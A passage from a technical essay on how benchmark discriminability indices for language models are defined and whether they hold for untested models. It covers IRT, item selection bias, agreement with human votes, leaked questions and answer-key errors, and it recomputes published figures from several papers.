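Among systems A to D, the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so the metric doesn't help in choosing between them. Including system E raises the correlation to 0.99. The metric is useful for identifying a very bad system, but a researcher deciding between A and D could easily take the 0.99 to mean that it helps with that choice too. Testing every metric on the same five systems would not prevent this mistake.

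A fixed set of models also goes out of date. The proof-checking task will still have a DI of 0.27 for these 24 models in ten years, even if every model then on sale scores 99%. Developers can replace old models with new ones, but they must then rerun every benchmark on the new set to keep the values comparable. Someone choosing between particular models can more simply calculate the index for those models alone. The dependence on the model set is then an advantage, because the value shows how well the benchmark separates the models they are considering.

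### A definition that needs no sample of models

Another approach is to state in advance which differences a benchmark must detect, and then require it to detect all of them. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, develops a definition of this kind. The setting is a benchmark in which a panel of simulated people, played by a language model, rates something such as an advertisement, and only the combined rating is reported. In its strictest form, the definition works as follows:

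1. Choose a way to measure the distance between two things under test, and a threshold r, the smallest distance worth detecting.
2. For every possible pair more than r apart, calculate a signal-to-noise ratio: (difference in expected scores)² ÷ (2 × variance of a single rating).
3. Take the lowest ratio, κ, as the benchmark's discriminability.

κ depends on the pair of tested models that is hardest to separate, not on the average gap between models, so adding a very weak model can't raise it.

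The definition also implies that a panel needs at least (2 ÷ κ) × ln(1/δ) ratings to keep the chance of ranking a pair in the wrong order below δ. The same calculation works for accuracy, with questions in place of simulated people. If the models score around 50%, a single answer has a variance of 0.25. If the smallest gap in expected accuracy is 5 points, κ is then 0.0025 ÷ 0.5, or 0.005, and keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% takes about 1,200 questions. A 2-point gap takes about 7,500.

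These numbers are somewhat conservative. If the noise is normally distributed, as Kang assumes, about 540 questions would be enough for the 5-point gap. Comparing the models on the same questions would usually reduce the number further.

The hardest part is choosing the distance. Kang suggests basing it on the changes that developers make, so r might be one edit to a prompt. But two very different prompts can be equally good, and a sound benchmark should then give them the same expected score, which makes κ zero. For AI models, the distance would have to be a difference in ability, not in design or training. Researchers would then need a measure of ability that doesn't come from the benchmark they are assessing.

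Kang describes the measure as a worst case, but the formal definition allows a chosen share q of the pairs to fall below κ. The chance of a wrong order is then at most q + δ. This prevents a few pairs of equally good models from reducing κ to zero, but someone has to decide how much weight each kind of pair gets. If most of the weight goes to pairs of one strong and one weak model, κ will be high for the same reason that DI is high in a mixed set. Only the strict version, with q set to zero, avoids this choice.

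The strict version can lead to a different choice of benchmark than DI does. Epoch AI's fitted curves for two benchmarks from an earlier section, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, give these expected scores:

| Capability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 23% |
| 140 | 24% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

For five models with these capabilities, DI would be 0.52 on ARC-AGI and 0.33 on WeirdML. But if the benchmark must separate any two models between 130 and 170 whose capabilities differ by at least 10, WeirdML is the better choice, provided the scores are about equally noisy. The smallest expected score gap between two such models is about 11 points on WeirdML and 4 on ARC-AGI, in both cases for models at 160 and 170. ARC-AGI is still the better choice for comparing only models between 140 and 150.

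So even the strict definition requires a choice of range, and a different range can reverse the result. The advantage is that the choice is explicit, whereas with a DI readers have to infer the range from the list of models. The strict definition also still requires test results. Epoch AI estimated both curves from models that had already taken the benchmarks, so the accuracy of the curves depends on those scores.

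## Does the index hold for models that were not tested?

An index describes the models used to calculate it, but most readers want to know about others, usually newer ones. A benchmark developer who reports a DI of 0.27 for 24 models hopes that the benchmark will also separate next year's releases. Research suggests that it often does when the new models resemble the old ones, but the evidence is much less reassuring when the new models are stronger or come from a different developer.

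### Who the tested models stand for

Pollsters can generalise from a sample because they draw it at random from a defined population, such as registered voters. Benchmark developers instead test the models they can afford and get access to. Nobody has defined the population of language models, and it would be hard to decide whether a model with ten users should count as much as one with a hundred million. A confidence interval for the index that treats the tested models as a random sample therefore has no clear meaning beyond those models.

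Models also come in families that share training data, architecture or both. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models, including 36 from Alibaba's Qwen line, on eight safety benchmarks. Among 134 of the models, 40-item tests could separate every pair on at least one benchmark, except for 41 pairs. In 24 of those pairs, both models were versions or sizes from the same developer.

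Related models provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose 24 models come from six families of four, and the correlation between the results of two models in the same family on an item is 0.5. The correction used earlier for related questions gives an effective sample size of 24 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 9.6, so the item's success rate is about as precise as one estimated from 10 unrelated models.

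A shared mistake can also make an item look more useful than it is. If 10 of 24 models belong to one family and all give the same wrong answer, while the other 14 answer correctly, the item separates 140 of the 276 pairs of models. But all 140 separations may come from a single flaw in one training set, and the item may not separate models in other families from one another.

### What item response theory promises

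Item response theory (IRT) may avoid this dependence. If its statistical model is correct, an item's difficulty and discrimination don't depend on which AI models researchers use to estimate them, a property psychometricians call invariance. A weak group and a strong group answer different shares of the items correctly, but for each item, both groups' results fall along the same curve relating ability to the probability of a correct answer.

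The estimates can still differ between studies, because each study sets its own ability scale. Take an item with discrimination 1 and difficulty 2. If researchers reset the scale to a group with an average ability of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the difficulty stays at (2 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 2, but the discrimination falls to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though the item's curve is the same. Researchers need to put two sets of estimates on a common scale before they compare them.

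*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) relies on invariance in practice. It estimates item properties from models that have already taken a benchmark, then holds them fixed to estimate the ability of a new model. This works only under several conditions:

- Equally able models must have the same chance of solving an item, whatever family they belong to.
- Once ability is known, success on one item must not make success on another more likely.
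- The original models must include some with abilities near the item's difficulty. If every model fails an item, the data show only that it is hard, not how hard.
- The prompts and scoring rules must stay the same.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares 22 models that appear on two public leaderboards, which record responses differently. The models' estimated abilities differ between the leaderboards even when the item properties are held fixed. Part of the difference seems to come from recording only a model's most probable answer instead of the probability it assigned to that answer.

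Difficulty appears to carry over to new settings better than discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selects items with IRT estimates from one language and checks how well they reproduce full-benchmark results in another. On MMLU, the correlation was 0.88 when the selection used difficulty alone, 0.78 when it also used discrimination, and 0.73 when it added guessing rates. A new language is not the same as a new model, but the result is a reason not to treat discrimination as a fixed property of an item.

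Even with perfect invariance, a benchmark's DI would still depend on which models were tested, because new models would fall on different parts of the items' curves. But invariance would let researchers predict the DI for any set of models whose abilities are known.

### Items chosen because they separated known models

Developers often keep the items that best separated the models they tested. An index computed on those same models will then be too high, because some of the items separated them by luck.

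An extreme example shows how large this effect can be. Ten equally good models answer 1,000 items, and each has a 50% chance of solving any item, independently of the others. A developer wrongly believes that five of them are strong and five weak, and keeps only the items solved by at least three more "strong" models than "weak" ones. About 55 items remain. On those items, the "strong" models average 82% and the "weak" ones 18%, and the DI is about 0.38. Ten new models of the same ability would have a DI of about 0.08 on the same 55 items, purely by chance.

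Real items are not pure noise, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the items with the highest discrimination in one group of models lost most of it in another. They split their models at random into two halves, chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the same items' discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. An item that by chance divides one half almost perfectly gets an enormous discrimination value, but it rarely divides the other half as well.

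When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added assumptions that rule out extreme values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. So most of the discrimination was real, but even this careful method overstated it. Both halves also came from the same pool of models, which is the easiest case for the index to hold.

Filtering items against a particular model causes a different bias. Suppose models A, B and C each solve half the items on a benchmark. B is closely related to A and gets the same result on 90% of items, while C's results are independent of A's. The developer makes the benchmark harder by deleting every item that A solves. A now scores 0%, B 10% and C 50%. DI rises from 0 to 0.33, which would count as strong discrimination, although the three models are equally good.

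The bias matters less if the filter resembles none of the models under comparison. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the science questions of ARC-Challenge as designed to defeat retrieval programs, which look for an answer in existing text. That design probably doesn't favour one current language model over another. But filtering against last year's model from a leading developer might well put that model's successors at a disadvantage.

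Selecting items without looking at any model's results avoids both problems. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) uses only the text of the questions to choose a varied subset. Such a subset can't be fitted to the tested models, but the text gives no direct information about which questions separate models.

### Benchmark²'s reduced benchmarks

Qian and colleagues built reduced versions of their fifteen benchmarks and tested them on three models that they had not used to select the items. They kept about 35% of the items, favouring those that contributed most to separation and those with few inversions. An inversion occurs when a larger model fails an item that a smaller model from the same family solves.

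The selection used eleven models. The three held-out ones were the base versions of Qwen2.5, which have not been trained to follow instructions. This table gives the range between the best and worst average scores in each subject, recomputed from the published results:

| Subject | Eleven models used for selection | Stretch | Three held-out models | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 → 93 points | 1.85 times | 33 → 44 points | 1.33 times |
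| General reasoning | 43 → 81 points | 1.86 times | 62 → 54 points | 0.87 times |
| Knowledge and understanding | 42 → 80 points | 1.91 times | 36 → 51 points | 1.45 times |

The selection nearly doubled the range in all three subjects for the models it was based on. For the held-out models, the range grew much less in two subjects and shrank in the third.

In mathematics, the selected items separated new models about as well as comparable old ones, so the result there isn't clear evidence of over-fitting. The weakest held-out model scored only 1.5% on the full benchmarks, so its score had almost no room to fall. The gap between the other two held-out models doubled, from 19 points on the full benchmarks to 39 on the selected items. Two of the original eleven models had similar scores to those two on the full benchmarks, and the gap between them grew from 21 to 44 points.

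The same comparison gives a worse result for general reasoning, where the gap between the two stronger held-out models grew by 28%, compared with 96% for two comparable original models. The result is better on the knowledge benchmarks, where the held-out models' gap grew by 65% and that of a roughly comparable original pair did not grow. With so few models, it is hard to say more than that the effect of the selection varied.

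Qian and colleagues conclude that their selection generalises strongly, because none of the held-out models moved more than two places in the ranking of all fourteen. But the held-out models have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and very different scores, so almost any reasonable set of items would put them in the same order. They also share an architecture with the Qwen2.5 models used in the selection, so the result doesn't show whether the selection would work for a new model family.

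The selection method may also be more complicated than necessary. Keeping items of medium difficulty raised the Discriminability Score from 0.34 to 0.47, as much as the researchers' method did, and preserved the ranking equally well. However, the researchers' method made the ranking more stable across samples of items (0.69 against 0.51).

### MetaEval and the random split

In MetaEval, Wang and colleagues used results from many more models, 213 from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They estimated item discrimination from 80% of the models and checked their predictions on the other 20%.

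Their definition of discrimination differs from IRT's. They assume that a model either knows an item or doesn't. Each answer option has a plausibility b, and if the model knows the item, the correct option gets an additional amount d. The chance of choosing the correct option is then:

e^(b + d) ÷ (e^(b + d) + the sum of e^b over the wrong options)

The item's discrimination, d, affects the chance of success only if the model knows the item. On a question with four equally plausible options, a model that doesn't know the item has a 25% chance of success. A model that knows it has a 71% chance if d is 2, but only an 11% chance if d is −1. A d of −1 may indicate a faulty question.

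This d measures how much knowing an item helps a model answer it correctly, so an item that every model knows can have a high d without separating them. MetaEval estimates each model's chance of knowing an item separately from d, and a reader needs both values to tell whether the item separates a particular group of models.

The fifth of items with the highest d ranked the leaderboard's models much as the full benchmarks did, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. On several benchmarks, the fifth with the lowest d tended to rank them in the opposite order. But these comparisons seem to cover all the models, including those used to calculate d, so they don't test the index on new models.

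Wang and colleagues selected up to 125 items from each of three smaller benchmarks and up to 300 from each of two larger ones. Models' scores on the selected items differed from their full-benchmark scores by 2.7 points on average, and by 2.3 points when the researchers also used their statistical model to predict the missing answers. The average error was smallest on MMLU-Pro, at 1.2 points with 300 items. A random sample of 300 items would be off by about 2.3 points on average for a model that scores 50%, so the method roughly halved the error.

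However, the split was random, and many models on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models. If a test model shares its base model with three others among the 213, the chance that none of those three was used to estimate the item properties is less than 1%. MetaEval's errors therefore show how well the method works for models similar to those used in the estimation.

Wang and colleagues could also have split the same models by release date or by family. Estimating the item properties from older models and testing them on newer ones would show whether the items stay informative as models improve. Leaving out every model from one developer would show whether d reflects ability or traits specific to particular families. A method could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

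### Stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, show how much the choice of split can matter. They compared eleven methods of predicting a model's full-benchmark score from a small number of items, on nineteen benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one experiment they divided the models at random. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and had to predict the scores of the top 30%. These are the average errors of four methods, each using 50 items:

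| Method | Random split | Weak models to strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on random items | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random items and a regression on older models' scores | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GP-IRT, which uses IRT to choose items and predict missing answers | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| AIPW, which predicts missing answers and corrects for bias | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

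The regression performed very well on the random split, but on stronger models its error was almost three times that of a plain average. Using 200 items instead of 50 only reduced that error from 13.6 to 11.1 points, because the relationship the method had learned no longer held. GP-IRT degraded much less, but it no longer did better than the plain average.

The errors also tended to be larger for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was less like that of the older models. This held for nearly every method except the plain average, which doesn't use older models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails when it is most needed, for new models at the frontier. That seems right for most methods, though AIPW still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

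*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) tested directly whether items that separate weaker models also separate stronger ones. The researchers split 70 models into the 14 best and the rest, and calculated each item's item–total correlation separately in the two groups. Items with high discrimination among the weaker models often had low discrimination among the 14. In some cases this was because all 14 solved the item. Some items that every weaker model failed did separate the stronger models.

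When the researchers split the models at random instead, the two sets of values agreed better. The estimate for each item is rough with only fourteen models, and rougher when the models are strong, because strong models have similar scores. But some items changed from useless to useful, or the reverse, which shows that some of the disagreement came from the models' abilities.

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which introduced GP-IRT, is more encouraging. It tested methods on the newest quarter of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and most methods still worked well. With 100 items per dataset, the best ones had average errors of about 2 points. The results probably differ from Zhang and colleagues' because new releases include many small models that are no better than older ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested only models that were stronger than all those used to fit the methods.

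A small average error doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking either. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* ranked its 70 models on the tinyBenchmarks subsets and found that, in the worst case, 12% of pairs were in the opposite order from the full benchmark. These reversals were more common among the better models. The tinyBenchmarks paper recommends periodically updating the selected items and IRT estimates with results from newer models.

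### New families

In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) selected items using 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other developers: Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen3-32B and Nova Pro. One of their methods used a fixed set of the items with the highest item–rest correlations, and they tried it on nine combinations of dataset and metric.

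The fixed set ranked the three new models perfectly on five of the nine, and almost always did so on a sixth. On both metrics for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it ranked them in what the researchers call roughly reverse order, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.27. A user could not have foreseen this from the results for the original 14 models.

Three models form only three pairs, so a correlation of −0.33 means that one pair was in the right order and two were not. On one of the two TruthfulQA metrics, all the models scored within 0.7 points of each other on the full test, so the right order is itself doubtful. This failure is a reason to test new model families, but it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

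Balkır and colleagues also tried a method that uses item difficulty to choose items for each model as the test proceeds. It ranked the new models better on average, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set and 0.58 for random items. This fits the finding from the multilingual tests that difficulty carries over better than discrimination.

### Checks that a designer can run

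A designer can't test models that don't exist yet, but can find out how much an index changes with the existing ones. Qian and colleagues' mathematics results show what different checks can reveal. All the DI values here are recomputed from the models' average scores on the five mathematics benchmarks:

| Models in the set | DI, full benchmarks | DI, reduced benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.21 | 0.38 |
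| Without the DeepSeek models | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Without the Llama models | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Without the Qwen2.5 models | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Without the Qwen3 models | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Best four only | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Three held-out models | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Leaving out one family at a time hardly changes DI, so no single family explains the high value. But the items behind the 0.36 in the right-hand column were still selected using results from the Qwen3 models, for example. A proper test of the reduced benchmarks would repeat the selection without one family and then compute DI for that family alone.

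Selecting items raised DI by more than 80% across all eleven models but by only about 30% among the best four, and most of the separation among those four comes from Qwen3-32B's lead. Qwen2.5-72B trailed the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 8 points on the full benchmarks but by less than 1 on the reduced ones, so the full benchmarks are better for choosing between those two.

Designers can also resample the models many times and report how much the index varies. Drawing whole families is better than drawing single models, because models from the same family are not independent. If the same model can be drawn twice, designers should ignore pairs of identical copies, because their gap is always zero. With eleven models drawn individually, counting those pairs would lower the average DI by about 9%.

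Resampling the models is informative only if the sets differ enough. *RIDE* (2025), a method for making mathematics questions harder, tested its difficulty estimates by adding five models to the original 35. The new and old estimates had a rank correlation of 1.00, but the two sets shared 35 models. Estimating difficulty separately from two halves of the models, with no model family in both, would have been a stricter test.

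The check closest to real use is to select the items using only models released before a cut-off date, then compute the index for models released afterwards. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which selects whole benchmarks instead of items, does this with several cut-off dates and also holds out each model family in turn. One practical problem is that developers stop reporting scores on some older benchmarks. With a cut-off of July 2024, 65 later models had a score on at least one of the five benchmarks chosen by one method, but only 12 had a score on any of those chosen by another. To avoid this, a benchmark's designers would have to keep running new models on it themselves.

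Other people can run most of these checks if the designers publish every model's result on every item. Total scores are enough to recompute DI for only the strongest models or with one family left out, but not to repeat the item selection or estimate each item's discrimination. The table of results doesn't have to include the questions, so designers can release it even if the test set is private. It should list each model's exact version, family and release date, as well as the prompt and scoring rule, since a change in the prompt or scoring rule can look like a change in the model.

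## Does a high index mean that better models score higher?

An index can stay high for new models and new families even when the benchmark's scores have nothing to do with how good the models are. For example, a benchmark could ignore models' answers and score them by the alphabetical order of their names. With 24 models, the first would get 100%, the last would get 0%, and the others would get evenly spaced scores in between. The DI would be 0.36, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou would call strong discrimination. The Discriminability Score would be 0.60, well above the 0.4 that Qian and colleagues consider good. A rerun would give exactly the same scores, so there would be no noise, and the benchmark would separate every pair of models.

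### The alphabetical objection

Discriminative power is the share of pairs of search systems that a metric separates significantly. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) objected to this measure in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, writing that a metric that ranked systems by name would be perfectly consistent but would hardly identify better search.

Webber and colleagues also tested a more realistic version of the problem. Human assessors can't judge every document, so they judge only those that at least one participating system ranked near the top, usually in its first 100 results. Researchers then treat all other documents as irrelevant. A metric that looks at 1,000 results per system could therefore give a system a higher score for resembling the others, because similar systems get each other's documents judged. This might have explained why nDCG, which counts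 results far down the list, separates so many pairs of systems. Webber and colleagues varied how many results the assessors judged and how many the metric counted, and found no sign of the effect.

In *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents*, Sakai (2013) ruled out metrics that use a system's name, which answers the alphabetical objection and Sanderson's similar Bing and Google example. He also paired discriminative power with a second criterion, the concordance test. This test takes the cases in which two metrics disagree about which of two result lists is better, and counts how often each metric agrees with a simple reference measure.

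Sakai's example concerns queries with several meanings, such as "office", which can mean a workplace or a software package. Two metrics for such queries, α-nDCG and D♯-nDCG, had almost the same discriminative power (49.5% and 50.0% of 190 pairs of systems). They disagreed about 236 pairs of result lists. When the lists were judged by their share of useful results, D♯-nDCG was correct in 73% of these cases and α-nDCG in 62%, with ties counted as correct for both. D♯-nDCG did far better still when the lists were judged by how many meanings they covered, but that measure makes up half of the D♯-nDCG formula. Sakai advises caution about the results. Even so, the 73% and 62% show a difference between the metrics that discriminative power did not detect.

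According to *What Matters in a Measure?*, search researchers commonly judge metrics by both sensitivity and validity.

### Is separation even necessary?

Hankins holds that discrimination is necessary for validity but not sufficient (see the first section). In Hankins's words, a high value of Ferguson's delta shows that "something is being discriminated, but not necessarily the thing intended". The alphabetical benchmark supports the claim that discrimination is not sufficient.

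The first half fails when the models are equal. Suppose a developer tests five copies of one model under different names on a valid benchmark of 400 items, and each copy scores about 80%. DI will be about 0.02 from noise alone if the copies' answers vary independently from run to run, and 0 if the copies always answer identically. A value near zero is correct here, but the alphabetical benchmark would give the same copies a DI of 0.50.

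Hankins's definition allows for this, since he also requires a questionnaire not to distinguish people who don't differ. His condition therefore has to be narrowed to require only that a valid benchmark separate models that really differ, provided it has enough items to detect the difference. This means a low index is evidence against a benchmark only if something else shows that the models differ. When Hankins illustrates poor discrimination with a scale on which eight of ten people get the same score, he stipulates that the ten are known to differ in quality of life. But he also defines discriminative questionnaires as those used when no external criterion exists, and without one nobody can know that the people differ.

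Developers can create such evidence on a small scale by running one model under two names, which should produce a tie, and by comparing a model with a deliberately weakened copy, which should score lower. The alphabetical benchmark would fail the first check.

### Agreement with other benchmarks and with model size

Qian and colleagues supplement their Discriminability Score with two measures that come closer to validity:

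- Cross-Benchmark Ranking Consistency (CBRC) = the average Kendall's τ between a benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from the other four benchmarks in its subject
- Capability Alignment Deviation (CAD) = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

Without ties, Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The inversion rate is the share of comparisons in which a larger model fails an item and a smaller model from the same family solves it. CAD is 1 when the inversion rate is 0, 0.55 when it is 5% and 0.30 when it is 10%, so a high CAD is good despite the word "deviation" in its name.

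They conclude that high discriminability and high alignment rarely occur together. MMLU-Pro has a Discriminability Score of 0.40 and an alignment score (CAD) of 0.36, while ARC, the school science test, has 0.11 and 0.87. The main exception is the mathematics competition AIME 2024, which scores 0.74 and 0.85.

The published figures don't support this conclusion well. MMLU-Pro's overall CAD value of 0.36 is probably a mistake, because a separate breakdown gives values between 0.51 and 0.57 for the four model families, and the overall value can't lie outside that range. Combining the four values gives 0.55, and the same calculation reproduces the published values of the other fourteen benchmarks to within 0.01.

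The researchers count discriminability above 0.4 and alignment above 0.6 as good. Three benchmarks have good discriminability, and all three also have good alignment, compared with only five of the other twelve. Across all fifteen, with MMLU-Pro corrected, the correlation between the two measures is 0.21. Without the three most discriminating benchmarks, it is −0.36, though this is weak evidence because only twelve benchmarks remain.

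CAD also depends heavily on difficulty. An inversion needs a small model that succeeds and a large one that fails, so there can be few inversions on a test that small models can't do or that large models find easy. This table compares the inversion rate with the rate that would occur if the two models' successes on an item were unrelated. All the figures except the Discriminability Scores and three of the CAD values are recomputed:

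| Benchmark | Discriminability Score | CAD | Inversion rate | Rate if successes were unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.19 |
| ARC | 0.11 | 0.87 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 0.21 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.55 (corrected) | 5.0% | 14.3% | 0.35 |
| SIQA (social reasoning) | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.2% | 19.9% | 0.61 |

SIQA still looks poor after this adjustment, so difficulty alone does not explain its low CAD. AIME still looks good, but its CAD is based on only four inversions in 300 comparisons.

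CAD assumes that the larger model in a family is the better one. This is mostly reasonable for these families, since the larger model had the higher total score in 149 of the 150 within-family comparisons and tied in the other. Size is a poor guide across families. For example, Qwen3-8B averaged slightly higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times as large. The researchers sensibly avoid cross-family comparisons.

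But a model that is better overall may not be better at everything. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who introduced TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in 2021, found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. CAD would have penalised their questions even though they worked as intended. Conversely, leaked questions could raise CAD, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. Deleting items with many inversions, as Qian and colleagues do for their reduced benchmarks, also makes larger models more likely to win on the remaining items.

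CBRC has a different weakness, because benchmarks that share a flaw will agree with each other, and one that correctly measures something new will disagree with the rest. The published CBRC values are also hard to rely on. MMLU-Pro's is 0.65, the lowest of the five knowledge benchmarks, but recomputing it from the published scores gives about 0.85, the highest.

AIME has the lowest CBRC of the fifteen benchmarks, at 0.52, and it is still the lowest when recomputed, at about 0.59. One reason is that the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 16 of the 30 problems and Qwen3-32B solved 11, while Qwen3-32B scored higher on the other four mathematics benchmarks. A five-problem lead on AIME is too small to be significant, as an earlier section showed. The problems had also been public for months before any of the tested models came out, so leakage could have affected the scores. AIME therefore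 has the highest overall quality score in the study but ranks these two models in the opposite order from the other mathematics benchmarks, and its scores can't show which model is better at mathematics.

### Agreement with people

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, compared benchmark results with human votes. Their benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, has 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A language model acts as judge and compares each tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The researchers defined three measures:

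- Separability: the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.
- Agreement: each pair counts as 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate it. The measure is the average.
- Pair Rank Brier Score: a penalty for misplaced confidence. If the better model was given a 90% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.1², or 0.01. If it was given a 60% chance, the penalty is 0.16.

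The alphabetical benchmark would have 100% separability and, on average, zero agreement. Li and colleagues write that none of their measures is meant to be sufficient on its own.

The first three rows here cover twenty leading models of early 2024. The last two compare prompts from WildChat, a separate collection of real conversations with ChatGPT:

| Benchmark | Separability | Agreement | Rank correlation with human votes |
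|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.90 |
| WildChat, 250 selected prompts | 86.7% | 88.6% | 0.92 |
| WildChat, 250 random prompts | 75.6% | 36.4% | 0.46 |

The random prompts are the clearest evidence that a benchmark can separate models with confidence and still rank them badly. They separated three-quarters of the model pairs, not much less than the selected prompts did, but their ranking correlated only moderately with the human one. Many real prompts are trivial (one example is "hi"), so the judge may have had little except style to compare.

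Agreement combines how many pairs a benchmark separates with how many of those it puts in the right order. A benchmark that separates 30 of 100 pairs and gets all of them right has an agreement of 0.30, while one that separates all 100 and gets 30 wrong has 0.40 (70 right minus 30 wrong, divided by 100). For several benchmarks, the reported agreement is higher than separability, which is impossible under the stated definition. The figures make sense if the average covers only the pairs that human votes separate. If so, MT-Bench put nearly every pair it separated in the right order, and its agreement is low because it separated so few. The random prompts probably put about a quarter of the pairs they separated in the wrong order. Reporting the numbers of right, wrong and unseparated pairs would avoid the confusion.

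Arena-Hard-Auto also takes its prompts from the same website as the votes, which probably helps the two agree. The selected WildChat prompts come from elsewhere and do nearly as well, so the shared source can't be the whole explanation.

Later work adopted the pairing. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports a separability of 84.4% for its own benchmark and 80% for Arena-Hard, and concludes that its benchmark differentiates models better. These percentages are consistent with a set of ten models, or 45 pairs, so the difference is two pairs. The agreement figures are more informative, because they imply that the new benchmark ordered all 38 pairs it separated the same way as the human votes, while Arena-Hard did so for 35 of its 36. *Auto-Arena* (2025), in which models debate each other and a committee of models picks the winner, reports a 92% correlation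 with human preferences for 15 models.

Votes are a reasonable standard for a chatbot, which is meant partly to please its users, but a weaker one for a mathematics or medical benchmark, because voters may not notice a wrong answer. The same limit applies to the human leaderboards that Zhou and colleagues used to check their selected items.

### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Models can score differently on a benchmark because some have seen the questions, as in the tutorial test from the first section. If five equally good models can each solve 60% of 1,000 items, but the training data of two included 300 of the items with their answers, those two score 72%. DI rises from about zero to 0.07, and the 12-point gap is more than five times its standard error.

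If the gap comes from leakage, it should disappear on new questions of the same kind written after the models were trained. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote such questions for GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. Several models did noticeably worse on the new questions, while the leading models' scores hardly changed. Such a test should compare how much each model's score drops, because if every model loses five points, the new questions may just be harder.

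Wrong answer keys usually reduce separation. On a four-option test, guessing alone shrinks the expected gap between models that know shares s and t of the answers to 0.75 × (s − t), by the formula from an earlier section. If a share e of the keys is wrong, models lose points on answers they know but still have a 25% chance when they guess, so the gap becomes:

(0.75 − e) × (s − t)

Models that know 90% and 50% of the answers would score 30 points apart if the answer key had no errors, and 27.6 points apart if 6% of the keyed answers were wrong. That error rate is realistic, because *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error of some kind.

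Errors in the answer key can also separate models' scores, especially among the best models. If a developer used one company's model to write a key in which 6% of the answers are wrong, related models may make the same mistakes and score up to six points higher than equally good rivals. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 94%, so a score well above that would suggest that the model had learned the errors or shared their source.

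Experts can check a key by answering the questions themselves without seeing the key or any model's answers. Reviewing only the items that strong models fail would take less work, but it would find mostly the errors that lower those models' scores and miss the ones that raise them. Reviewing a random sample of items avoids this bias.

### Length and format

Strict matching on Pall's regulation benchmark separated models partly by how well they followed the expected format. When people or language models judge the answers, length and layout can have a similar effect. Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena turn such judgments into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings. A version that allows for style adds a term for length:

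P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(rating of A − rating of B + β × extra length of A)))

If β is 0.2 per hundred words, a model whose answers are 200 words longer will beat an equally good rival about 60% of the time. With enough votes, any significance test will separate the two models. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, Arena-Hard 2.0 has an option to control for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes an example leaderboard with style control.

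This correction can overcorrect, because better models may write longer answers that cover more of what the user needs, and a statistical adjustment can't fully separate that from padding. Researchers can test the effect of style by having an editor lengthen or reformat a model's answers without changing their content, then submitting both versions to the same judges. If the edited version wins more often, part of the spread on the leaderboard probably comes from style.

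### General capability in safety benchmarks

A more capable model may also score higher on a safety benchmark without being any safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined each model's results on general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely this score correlated with results on various safety benchmarks. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, on which larger models had once done worse. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

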